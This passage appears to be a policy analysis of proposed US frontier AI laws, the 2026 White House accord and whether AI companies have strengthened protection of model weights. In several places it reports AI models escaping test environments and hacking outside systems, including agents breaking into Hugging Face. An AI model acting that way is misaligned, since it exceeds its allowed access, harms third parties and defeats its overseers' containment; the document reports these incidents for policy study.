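Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the oldest of these bills, on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill came out of their June draft, which House Democrats had rejected. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption of state laws made it harmful on balance. The July bill kept a preemption clause but narrowed it. Trahan's revised version would not preempt stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though the two are still talking.

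Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act a day later, in a release carried by Targeted News Service.

The table draws on Hashim and colleagues' comparison, the sponsors' announcements and the July text of the FRONTIER Act. "Not mentioned" means that neither the comparison nor the announcements refer to such a provision, but the bill may still contain one.

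| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Regulator | New, in Commerce | New, in Commerce | New, in Commerce |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block models | Yes; in the July text, for an imminent catastrophic risk | No release without approval | Commerce secretary can block a release |
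| Securing weights | July text: publish and follow a plan, report thefts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Start | July text: federal rules within 180 days, company plans within about a year | Not mentioned | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls that practice a "de facto" licensing system. SAFE would go furthest, requiring models to meet safety standards set by the government and letting officials limit how fast a company's models improve.

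### What the FRONTIER Act would do for model weights

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with weights directly. Its main duties would apply to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million over three years. Each would have to publish and follow a safety framework covering cybersecurity to protect nonpublic weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer".

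That resembles California's SB 53, but the FRONTIER Act would give companies less discretion. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, including the part on weights, and an independent auditor would check every year whether each company had followed its framework. This power might let the under secretary demand a particular level of protection, or only list topics that a framework has to discuss. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as having no binding federal safety standards, so it is safer to assume that the under secretary could only list topics.

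The fines would be much larger than California's. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a company could owe up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continued. After ignoring its own plan for 200 days, a company could owe $200 million, the yearly cost of good security in the running example.

The July text would also close the gap in state law on espionage by requiring a company to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any theft of them, even if nobody was hurt. Senator Gillibrand's bill would impose a similar duty, but only on Pentagon contractors.

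The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess their safeguards continuously. Its assessors could see unredacted records at any time, so they would be less likely to mistake a well-written policy for good security. They would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers risks from storing a model, so an assessor could argue that badly guarded weights fail the test if a thief might use them to build a cyber weapon. It probably doesn't cover a theft whose only harm is that the United States loses its lead over China.

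### An emergency power with conditions

In June, Anthropic spent more than two weeks guessing what would satisfy the Commerce Department. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but each order would have to state what the company must do to end the suspension. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a fast hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

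A company would have much more reason to comply under these rules, because it would know that compliance ends the order. Defying an order could also bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. But the bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer use export law for that purpose, and companies might fear a sudden letter less. That would probably be a good trade for lab security, since the June order gave companies little reason to guard their weights.

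The under secretary might struggle to do the job. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the position in a single line of its definitions and gives the official 180 days to write all the required rules.

### Agents again

The other two proposals seem more concerned with what models do. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which explains the SAFE AI Act, Rep. Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others. That would cover another Hugging Face break-in, but probably not a deliberate attack by a spy using a stolen model.

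SAFE could still improve security against theft. The government could include weight protection in its safety standards, and evaluators working inside a company would have a good chance of noticing careless access controls. They would also test models before the company used them internally, when many of the most valuable weights are still secret. MONITOR requires approval at release, so a company that kept its best model to itself might not need approval.

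After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, an original sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add provisions to the bill on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A confirmed theft of weights might prompt similar amendments, but Congress has not yet had one to respond to.

### A center without powers

A fourth proposal would let the government learn more about lab security but not enforce it. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (June 2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation by law. The center would resemble the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested Anthropic's safeguards.

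The new center would evaluate and improve defences against model extraction, tampering and attacks through suppliers. It would help write voluntary standards, including for data centre security, and assess whether companies were adopting them. Those assessments could be useful, because Congress must be able to tell whether companies are ignoring the standards before it can credibly threaten to act if they do.

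But the text gives the center no regulatory or enforcement power, and bars federal, state and local governments from using the information a company gives it to regulate the related activity. Companies would probably be more candid as a result, but a company could also admit to weak defences, leave them unchanged and face no consequence from the admission. The text authorises $20 million a year for the center, a tenth of what one company spends on good security in the running example, and the center would close after five years.

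### From bill to law

Bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced, so the three main proposals have less than a month left. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The original FRONTIER Act was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

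The Senate was no quicker. In September, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). On 29 September, one senator's objection reportedly stopped a bill that would have made government review of models compulsory. A single objection can stop a bill only when its supporters try to pass it by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote. Few controversial bills have unanimous support, so the objection does not show that a majority opposed this one.

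The November elections improved the odds of regulation. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control of Congress in January, which would let them choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. They would probably still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. If President Trump vetoed a bill, supporters would need two thirds of those voting in each chamber to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted.

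Trump has been too inconsistent for anyone to predict a veto confidently. In September he said that he would not stifle growth but might appoint a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). His administration already reviews the strongest models before release, so he might accept a law that made its power to do so more secure, but he would have less reason to accept one that let a court overrule the administration.

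The draft that dropped the preemption clause also lost its Republican co-leader, though it is unclear whether one caused the other. Restoring the clause is an obvious concession to offer. It might attract Republicans and companies that want a single national rule, but it could drive away Democrats. The issue does not divide neatly by party, however. Maloy, the only Republican behind any of the three main proposals, praised SAFE for leaving room for Utah to write its own safeguards.

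### Polls and donations

Public opinion favours action. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September, quoted by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. In an AI Policy Institute poll cited by Representative Lieu's office, 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed way to shut AI systems down. Lieu, a Democrat, used the poll to promote a bill with that requirement, which he introduced with Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican.

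These numbers make a law more likely, but they don't show how many people would change their vote over AI. Voters can also worry about AI without caring whether someone has stolen a model's weights, so a legislator can respond with rules on chatbots, jobs or data centres and leave out lab security.

Industry money may work against regulation. The Straits Times reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. But the donation did not stop the White House from asking OpenAI the following June to restrict its next model.

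### Hearings need no signature

Congress can put pressure on companies without passing a law. The majority party's committee chairs in either chamber can usually issue subpoenas, which the president cannot veto. Hashim and colleagues describe legislators of both parties attacking Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at hearings in December, with subpoenas for the company's board likely to follow. A committee could similarly question AI executives about the access controls, Chinese staff and thefts that Senators Banks and Grassley asked about in April.

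The law firm WilmerHale expects congressional oversight of AI to increase in 2027. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress. It also advises them to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators.

That is sensible legal advice, but it could weaken security. If a company promises to keep out foreign intelligence services and fails, a hostile committee can use the broken promise against it, so its lawyers may prefer a vaguer promise. Hearings would help most if committees also demanded explanations from companies that had promised little.

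### When companies ask for the rule

Many people in the industry want Congress to act. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office presents a House bill on monitoring self-improving AI as a direct response to the statement. Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he was glad the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation", and that the law should bind all companies.

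One of the most detailed requests came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs and a government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry bending regulation to serve its own interests.

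That charge doesn't fit parts of Amodei's plan well. The waiting period would most hurt the company with the strongest models, and Anthropic has been at or near the front. The charge fits compulsory assessments better, because a large company that already does them can more easily afford them than a small rival can.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, gives sceptics more grounds for doubt. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not have needed a licence, and that the government could have blocked a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release harder than it already was, and could forestall stronger rules later. Anthropic said that the draft's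 wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

Sacks thinks Anthropic wants too much regulation, and Hashim thinks it wants too little. But a company could want a law that is too weak to constrain it and still expensive for its competitors. Amodei's November plan is much tougher than the October draft, so the bill Anthropic's lobbyists support in 2027 will be better evidence of what the company wants than either document.

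A company that wants a law will not improve its security to prevent one, but its competitors might. In another invented example, company A already has good security and company B does not. A mandate would force B to spend $150 million to catch up, and B would have to raise its prices. A would spend $20 million on audits but make $60 million in profit from customers who leave B. A would gain $40 million overall, so it lobbies for the law.

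If B improved its security voluntarily, A would get those customers anyway, and the law would only add the cost of the audits. A would then stop lobbying, which would make the law less likely. But B would pay the $150 million and lose the customers just as it would under the mandate, so it would do better to wait and hope that A fails. If A wants the law because it fears what badly protected models could do, A might keep lobbying even after B improved, to stop B from cutting its security later.

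### How likely must a law seem?

The earlier calculation was about how far a company could lower the chance of a mandate by behaving well. A company usually can't do much to lower the chance of an industry-wide law, because Congress will not drop a bill to reward one careful company. But a company may also spend early to be ready if the law passes.

With the earlier figures, having good security a year before the law requires it costs a company a net $150 million. If the law passes and the company is not ready, it faces extra costs from rushed work, fines or delayed releases. Preparing early makes sense when the chance that the law passes, multiplied by those extra costs, is at least $150 million. The extra costs in the table are invented.

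| If the law passes and the company is unprepared | Extra cost | Chance of a law needed to justify preparing now |
|---|---|---|
| It has plenty of time to catch up | $50m | No chance is high enough |
| It has to rush the work | $300m | 50% |
| It rushes and pays large fines | $600m | 25% |
| It cannot release its best model for months | $1.5bn | 10% |

Only a law with a real security standard for weights would matter here, and that is less likely than an AI law of some kind. If Congress had a 60% chance of passing a frontier AI bill by January 2029, the bill had a 50% chance of avoiding or overcoming a Trump veto, and one such law in three included a real standard, the overall chance would be 10%. Those guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even at 20%, though, only a company that expected to lose access to its market would spend $150 million on security now.

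Cheaper measures are worth taking even if a law is much less likely. If keeping detailed logs of who accesses the weights costs a net $5 million a year, and lacking them when the law arrives would cost $100 million, a 5% chance of the law is enough to justify the logs. Companies that think Congress might act should therefore start with logs, audits and incident reporting, and put off building the isolated facilities that might stop a foreign intelligence service.

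SAFE's 18-month delay gives companies another reason to put off that work, because a company that could finish it in a year would lose little by waiting for the vote. But if a secure facility takes three years to build, a company that waited would miss the deadline by 18 months, so a much smaller chance of a law would justify starting now.

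## Have AI companies become more secure under these threats?

Outsiders can see very little of how an AI company guards its model weights. The most systematic early evidence is a study of promises companies made to the Biden administration.

### What companies could show by the end of 2024

In July 2023 seven companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insider threats to protect their proprietary and unreleased model weights. In its announcement, the White House called weights "the most essential part of an AI system". Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

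In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues assessed how well all 16 companies had kept their commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and counted only evidence the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or news reports. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on about three quarters of them. The whole team settled the rest.

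Three of the indicators were about weights: whether the company used specific cybersecurity practices to protect them, had a programme for detecting insider threats, and limited access to the staff who needed it. Companies scored 17% on average, compared with 53% across all eight commitments, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two indicators out of three. Only Anthropic described a programme against insider threats. (The body of the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes add up to about 17%.)

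These figures probably understate how secure the companies were. Companies got no points for defences they kept secret to avoid helping thieves, and the commitments did not oblige them to publish this information. Several of the 11, such as Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, hardly develop frontier models. Meta also scored zero, but it was publishing the weights of its main models at the time and so had less to protect. The five of the 16 companies that later signed the 2026 White House accord (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia) averaged about 33%, which is still low.

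The study stopped collecting evidence three weeks before President Trump took office, so it can't show whether any later threat worked. The first seven companies to sign the 2023 commitments averaged 69% across all of them, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, signing mostly reflected good practices the companies already had.

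### A promise that Anthropic loosened

Much of the detailed public evidence since then comes from Anthropic, so it may be a poor guide to the rest of the industry. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect that May, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptably low. The promise was still in place four months after Trump revoked Biden's order, so the loss of that federal requirement did not immediately end it.

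Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in early 2026 with version 3.0. The old policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic now argues that some of its commitments, including protections drawn from RAND's scale of security levels, make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind.

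Among its other reasons, Anthropic said that government action on AI safety had been slow and that politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It also cited RAND's view that companies could not yet reliably keep out the most capable states and would need help from national security agencies to do so.

This is unusually direct evidence that a weak threat of regulation can affect a company's promises, and it fits the earlier example of free-riding among five companies. A law that bound Anthropic's competitors would remove one of the reasons Anthropic gave for loosening its promise. But a company that expected to miss its own standard would also find it convenient to blame Washington and its rivals. Nor does a looser promise prove that the company weakened its actual security measures.

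Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates industry-wide recommendations from the company's own roadmap and provides for outside review of its risk reports. The company can also change the roadmap, though its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a public archive of goals it has completed or meaningfully modified.

Anthropic set one of those goals before June's export order, so the order wasn't the reason for it. In February 2026 the company gave itself until 1 January 2027 to become as good at finding ways around its own safeguards as hundreds of outside testers, and it met the goal on 6 October. Because the order was also about a jailbreak, it would be easy to credit it for the result, but at most it made Anthropic work faster. The goal also concerned misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, not theft.

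Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses model weight security in less than a page, as one of the measures that could stop a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend). Some brevity is reasonable, since a full description would help a thief, but it leaves readers unable to tell whether the weights were safer than a year earlier.

### After the break-ins

The security failures that companies disclosed in 2026 mostly involved their own models escaping. Anthropic reported three such incidents on 30 July, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported another involving an Anthropic model. On 31 August, Anthropic admitted "a failure of operational security" in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and described changes it had made over the previous month.

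OpenAI also acknowledged, in a report on 26 August, that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Basu recounts that a month later the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the company knew about the danger but did not act until after the harm.

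Anthropic made its August changes before California opened its investigation of OpenAI in September. There was already some government pressure, because Senator Banks had asked the Treasury about oversight of unreleased models. But the simplest explanation for the changes is that the incidents embarrassed Anthropic and revealed what was broken.

Anthropic took a more costly step in November, when it announced a delay of at least six weeks to its latest model. Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes this as a delay to training. Anthropic planned to use the time to develop new protections, including against unauthorised hacking by the model. Dario Amodei said that he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as quoted in Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay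 for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

A delay like this is better evidence that a company is serious than a new policy is, because the company loses time to its competitors. It is weaker evidence that a threat worked. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) presents the company's steps as voluntary moves towards legislation he wants Congress to pass. A company that wants a law may act early to show that the law is practical, not to prevent it.

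### What the White House accord covers

The accord that Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026 has the formal title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of its short text, which commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment
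- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

None of the reported wording requires a company to protect its model weights, so a company could satisfy the accord while leaving them easy to steal. The first commitment mentions cybersecurity, but as one of the areas in which companies must monitor their models, alongside biological and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino links this wording to the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

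The accord is weaker on this subject than the 2023 commitments, which mentioned both model weights and insider threats. The 2023 commitments have not formally lapsed. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covered the same issues, and Wang and colleagues note that the end of Biden's executive order did not undo them. But Musk's company xAI, which signed the accord, was not one of the 16 companies that made the earlier commitments.

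The accord has no penalties. Its signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, which is a very mild threat, and said they would carry out the steps whether or not a law required them. Even if Congress wrote the accord into law, it would not set a security standard for model weights. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu.

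### The task force and its deadlines

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs it, and its vice chairs include Federal Trade Commission head Andrew Ferguson and the Pentagon's Emil Michael. In October the force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

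The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House published dates that the force had agreed with the six companies. The table follows Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| What each company agreed to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
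| A public plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A target date for an independent committee of the board to meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Dates make it easier to notice when a company does nothing. But hiring an auditor is much easier than passing an audit, and the companies have not agreed when the auditors must finish. The minimum standards are internal, so the six companies could each adopt different ones. The last item commits them only to "aim" for a meeting.

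The auditors could still improve lab security if their contracts are broad enough. An auditor that checks whether a model can escape from a test environment will look at network connections and stolen passwords, which a spy could also exploit. To learn whether the company could resist a foreign intelligence service, the auditor would also have to try to bribe an engineer or copy a large file unnoticed. None of the published deadlines requires such tests.

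The people on the force give companies slightly more reason to follow the accord than its text does. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so Ferguson might have a case against a company that publicly promised an audit and then avoided it. Michael wrote the memo that justified labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, and companies will remember that. But officials have not connected any of these powers to the deadlines, so companies don't know what would happen if they missed one.

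### A request about cryptography

The government's concerns were more closely related to theft in a dispute over cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption. While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect internet traffic and told the government. The NSA then asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to a New York Times report of 3 December summarised by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

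VandeHei (2026) adds in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Google had reported similar, though lesser, progress and that the private conversations had begun in the summer. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) responded in a joint statement on 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings, "tightened security around our most capable models" and decided not to publish their methods. They did not announce a pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

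They also promised to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. These methods rest on different mathematics, and the weaknesses do not affect the American government's standards for them. The move would help protect the companies' data and messages from anyone who learned to exploit the older methods, but it would not stop an employee from copying a file.

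The episode resembles the bargain that Segerson and Miceli modelled, in which a company offers a cheaper measure to avoid a costlier one. A research pause could have set the companies back months in a fast-moving field, while securing a set of findings costs little. If the government opened by demanding a pause, it may have settled for better security as a compromise.

However, the request may have made little difference. The companies had reported the weaknesses themselves, so they already took the danger seriously. They would probably have restricted such findings without being asked, since a leak could have damaged the banks and technology firms they sell to. They also gave no details of the tighter security, so outsiders can't judge how much it would hinder a thief.

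On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The agency may be objecting to the word "pause" while accepting that it asked for limits, or the reports may be wrong about what it requested. Clayton's public statement on 5 December didn't mention a pause. He wrote that companies must act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord" (quoted in *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). He was using the accord to support a demand that goes well beyond its text, which suggests that a vague promise can be useful to officials as well as to companies.

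VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the leading companies face a stronger threat than public documents show, and some of their security measures may be a response to private warnings. That would be hard to confirm, because the companies and the government both have reasons to keep their conversations secret.

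### Threats, customers or fear of thieves?

Government pressure has changed how companies release models. Anthropic added a classifier after the June export order, and OpenAI staggered the launch of GPT-5.6 because the White House asked it to. The effect of this pressure on the companies' measures against theft is harder to judge, since they had several other reasons to take them.

Customers are one source of pressure besides regulation. In early September Anthropic introduced a system that monitors for misuse automatically without keeping business customers' data (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). A bank that sends confidential files to an AI model would want such a system whether or not Congress was debating a law. But the system mainly protects customers, and a company could satisfy them completely while neglecting to secure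 the weights of a model it has never sold.

Investors may matter more. In early September OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to reassure Wall Street and governments at once. That week OpenAI said it would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities of its new Astra model to trusted testers. Basu reports that by the end of the month OpenAI had postponed its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".

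A rising share price could give an AI company much of the incentive to invest in security that a regulatory threat is supposed to provide. Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. If a theft of its best model reduced a $2 trillion valuation by just 1%, shareholders would lose $20 billion. Security that lowered the yearly chance of such a theft by five percentage points would then be worth $1 billion a year to them, five times the $200 million cost in the running example. With those figures, the company would buy the security without any regulatory threat. The argument is weaker if investors would react little to a theft, or if the company expects never to discover one.

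The company might also be worried about theft, or it might have already planned the work. These explanations predict different things, so researchers with access to the right records could tell them apart.

| Main reason for better security | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Threat of regulation | Spending rises after a threat and falls when the threat fades |
| Customers | The company improves what buyers ask about, such as certificates and data handling, more than its defences around unreleased models |
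| Investors | Spending rises before a share sale and when the company's value grows |
| Fear of theft | Spending follows the quality of the models and warnings about spies, whatever Washington does |
| The company's own plans | Managers approved the budget before the threat |

Budgets and board minutes would be the most useful records, because their dates would show which decisions came before a threat and which came after. A company that approved an isolated data centre in March 2026 could not have been responding to the June export order. If it doubled its security budget in July and its minutes mention the Commerce Department, the order is probably the reason. Outsiders rarely see such documents, but a congressional committee could subpoena them, and California may obtain some from OpenAI in its lawsuit. Published replies to the letter from Senators Banks and Grassley would also have helped.

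Comparing companies would also help. Suppose outside experts rated a company's defences at 40 out of 100 before an order and 60 a year later. If a similar company that faced no order went from 40 to 55 over the same year, the order would account for only about five of the 20 points. But it is hard to find a similar company that the order didn't affect. OpenAI saw what happened to Anthropic in June and presumably tightened its own security in response, so comparing those two would understate the effect. A French company such as Mistral would be less exposed to pressure from Washington, but it has to comply with the EU's AI Act, which could also affect its security.

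Repeating the 2025 study with newer documents could easily mislead. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. A company that scored zero in 2024 because it had published nothing could now gain a point by describing the same defences it had then. If only Meta gained a point this way among the five companies that signed both the 2023 commitments and the accord, the group's average would rise from 33% to 40% even though no company had improved its security.

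Regular break-in tests would avoid that problem. If the same outside team tried to steal a dummy weights file from each company every six months, with the same staff and budget, a falling success rate would be good evidence of better security. Comparing the dates of the improvements with the dates of orders, share sales and known espionage might then suggest what caused them. The auditors that the six companies have promised to hire by 31 December could run such tests if the companies let them.
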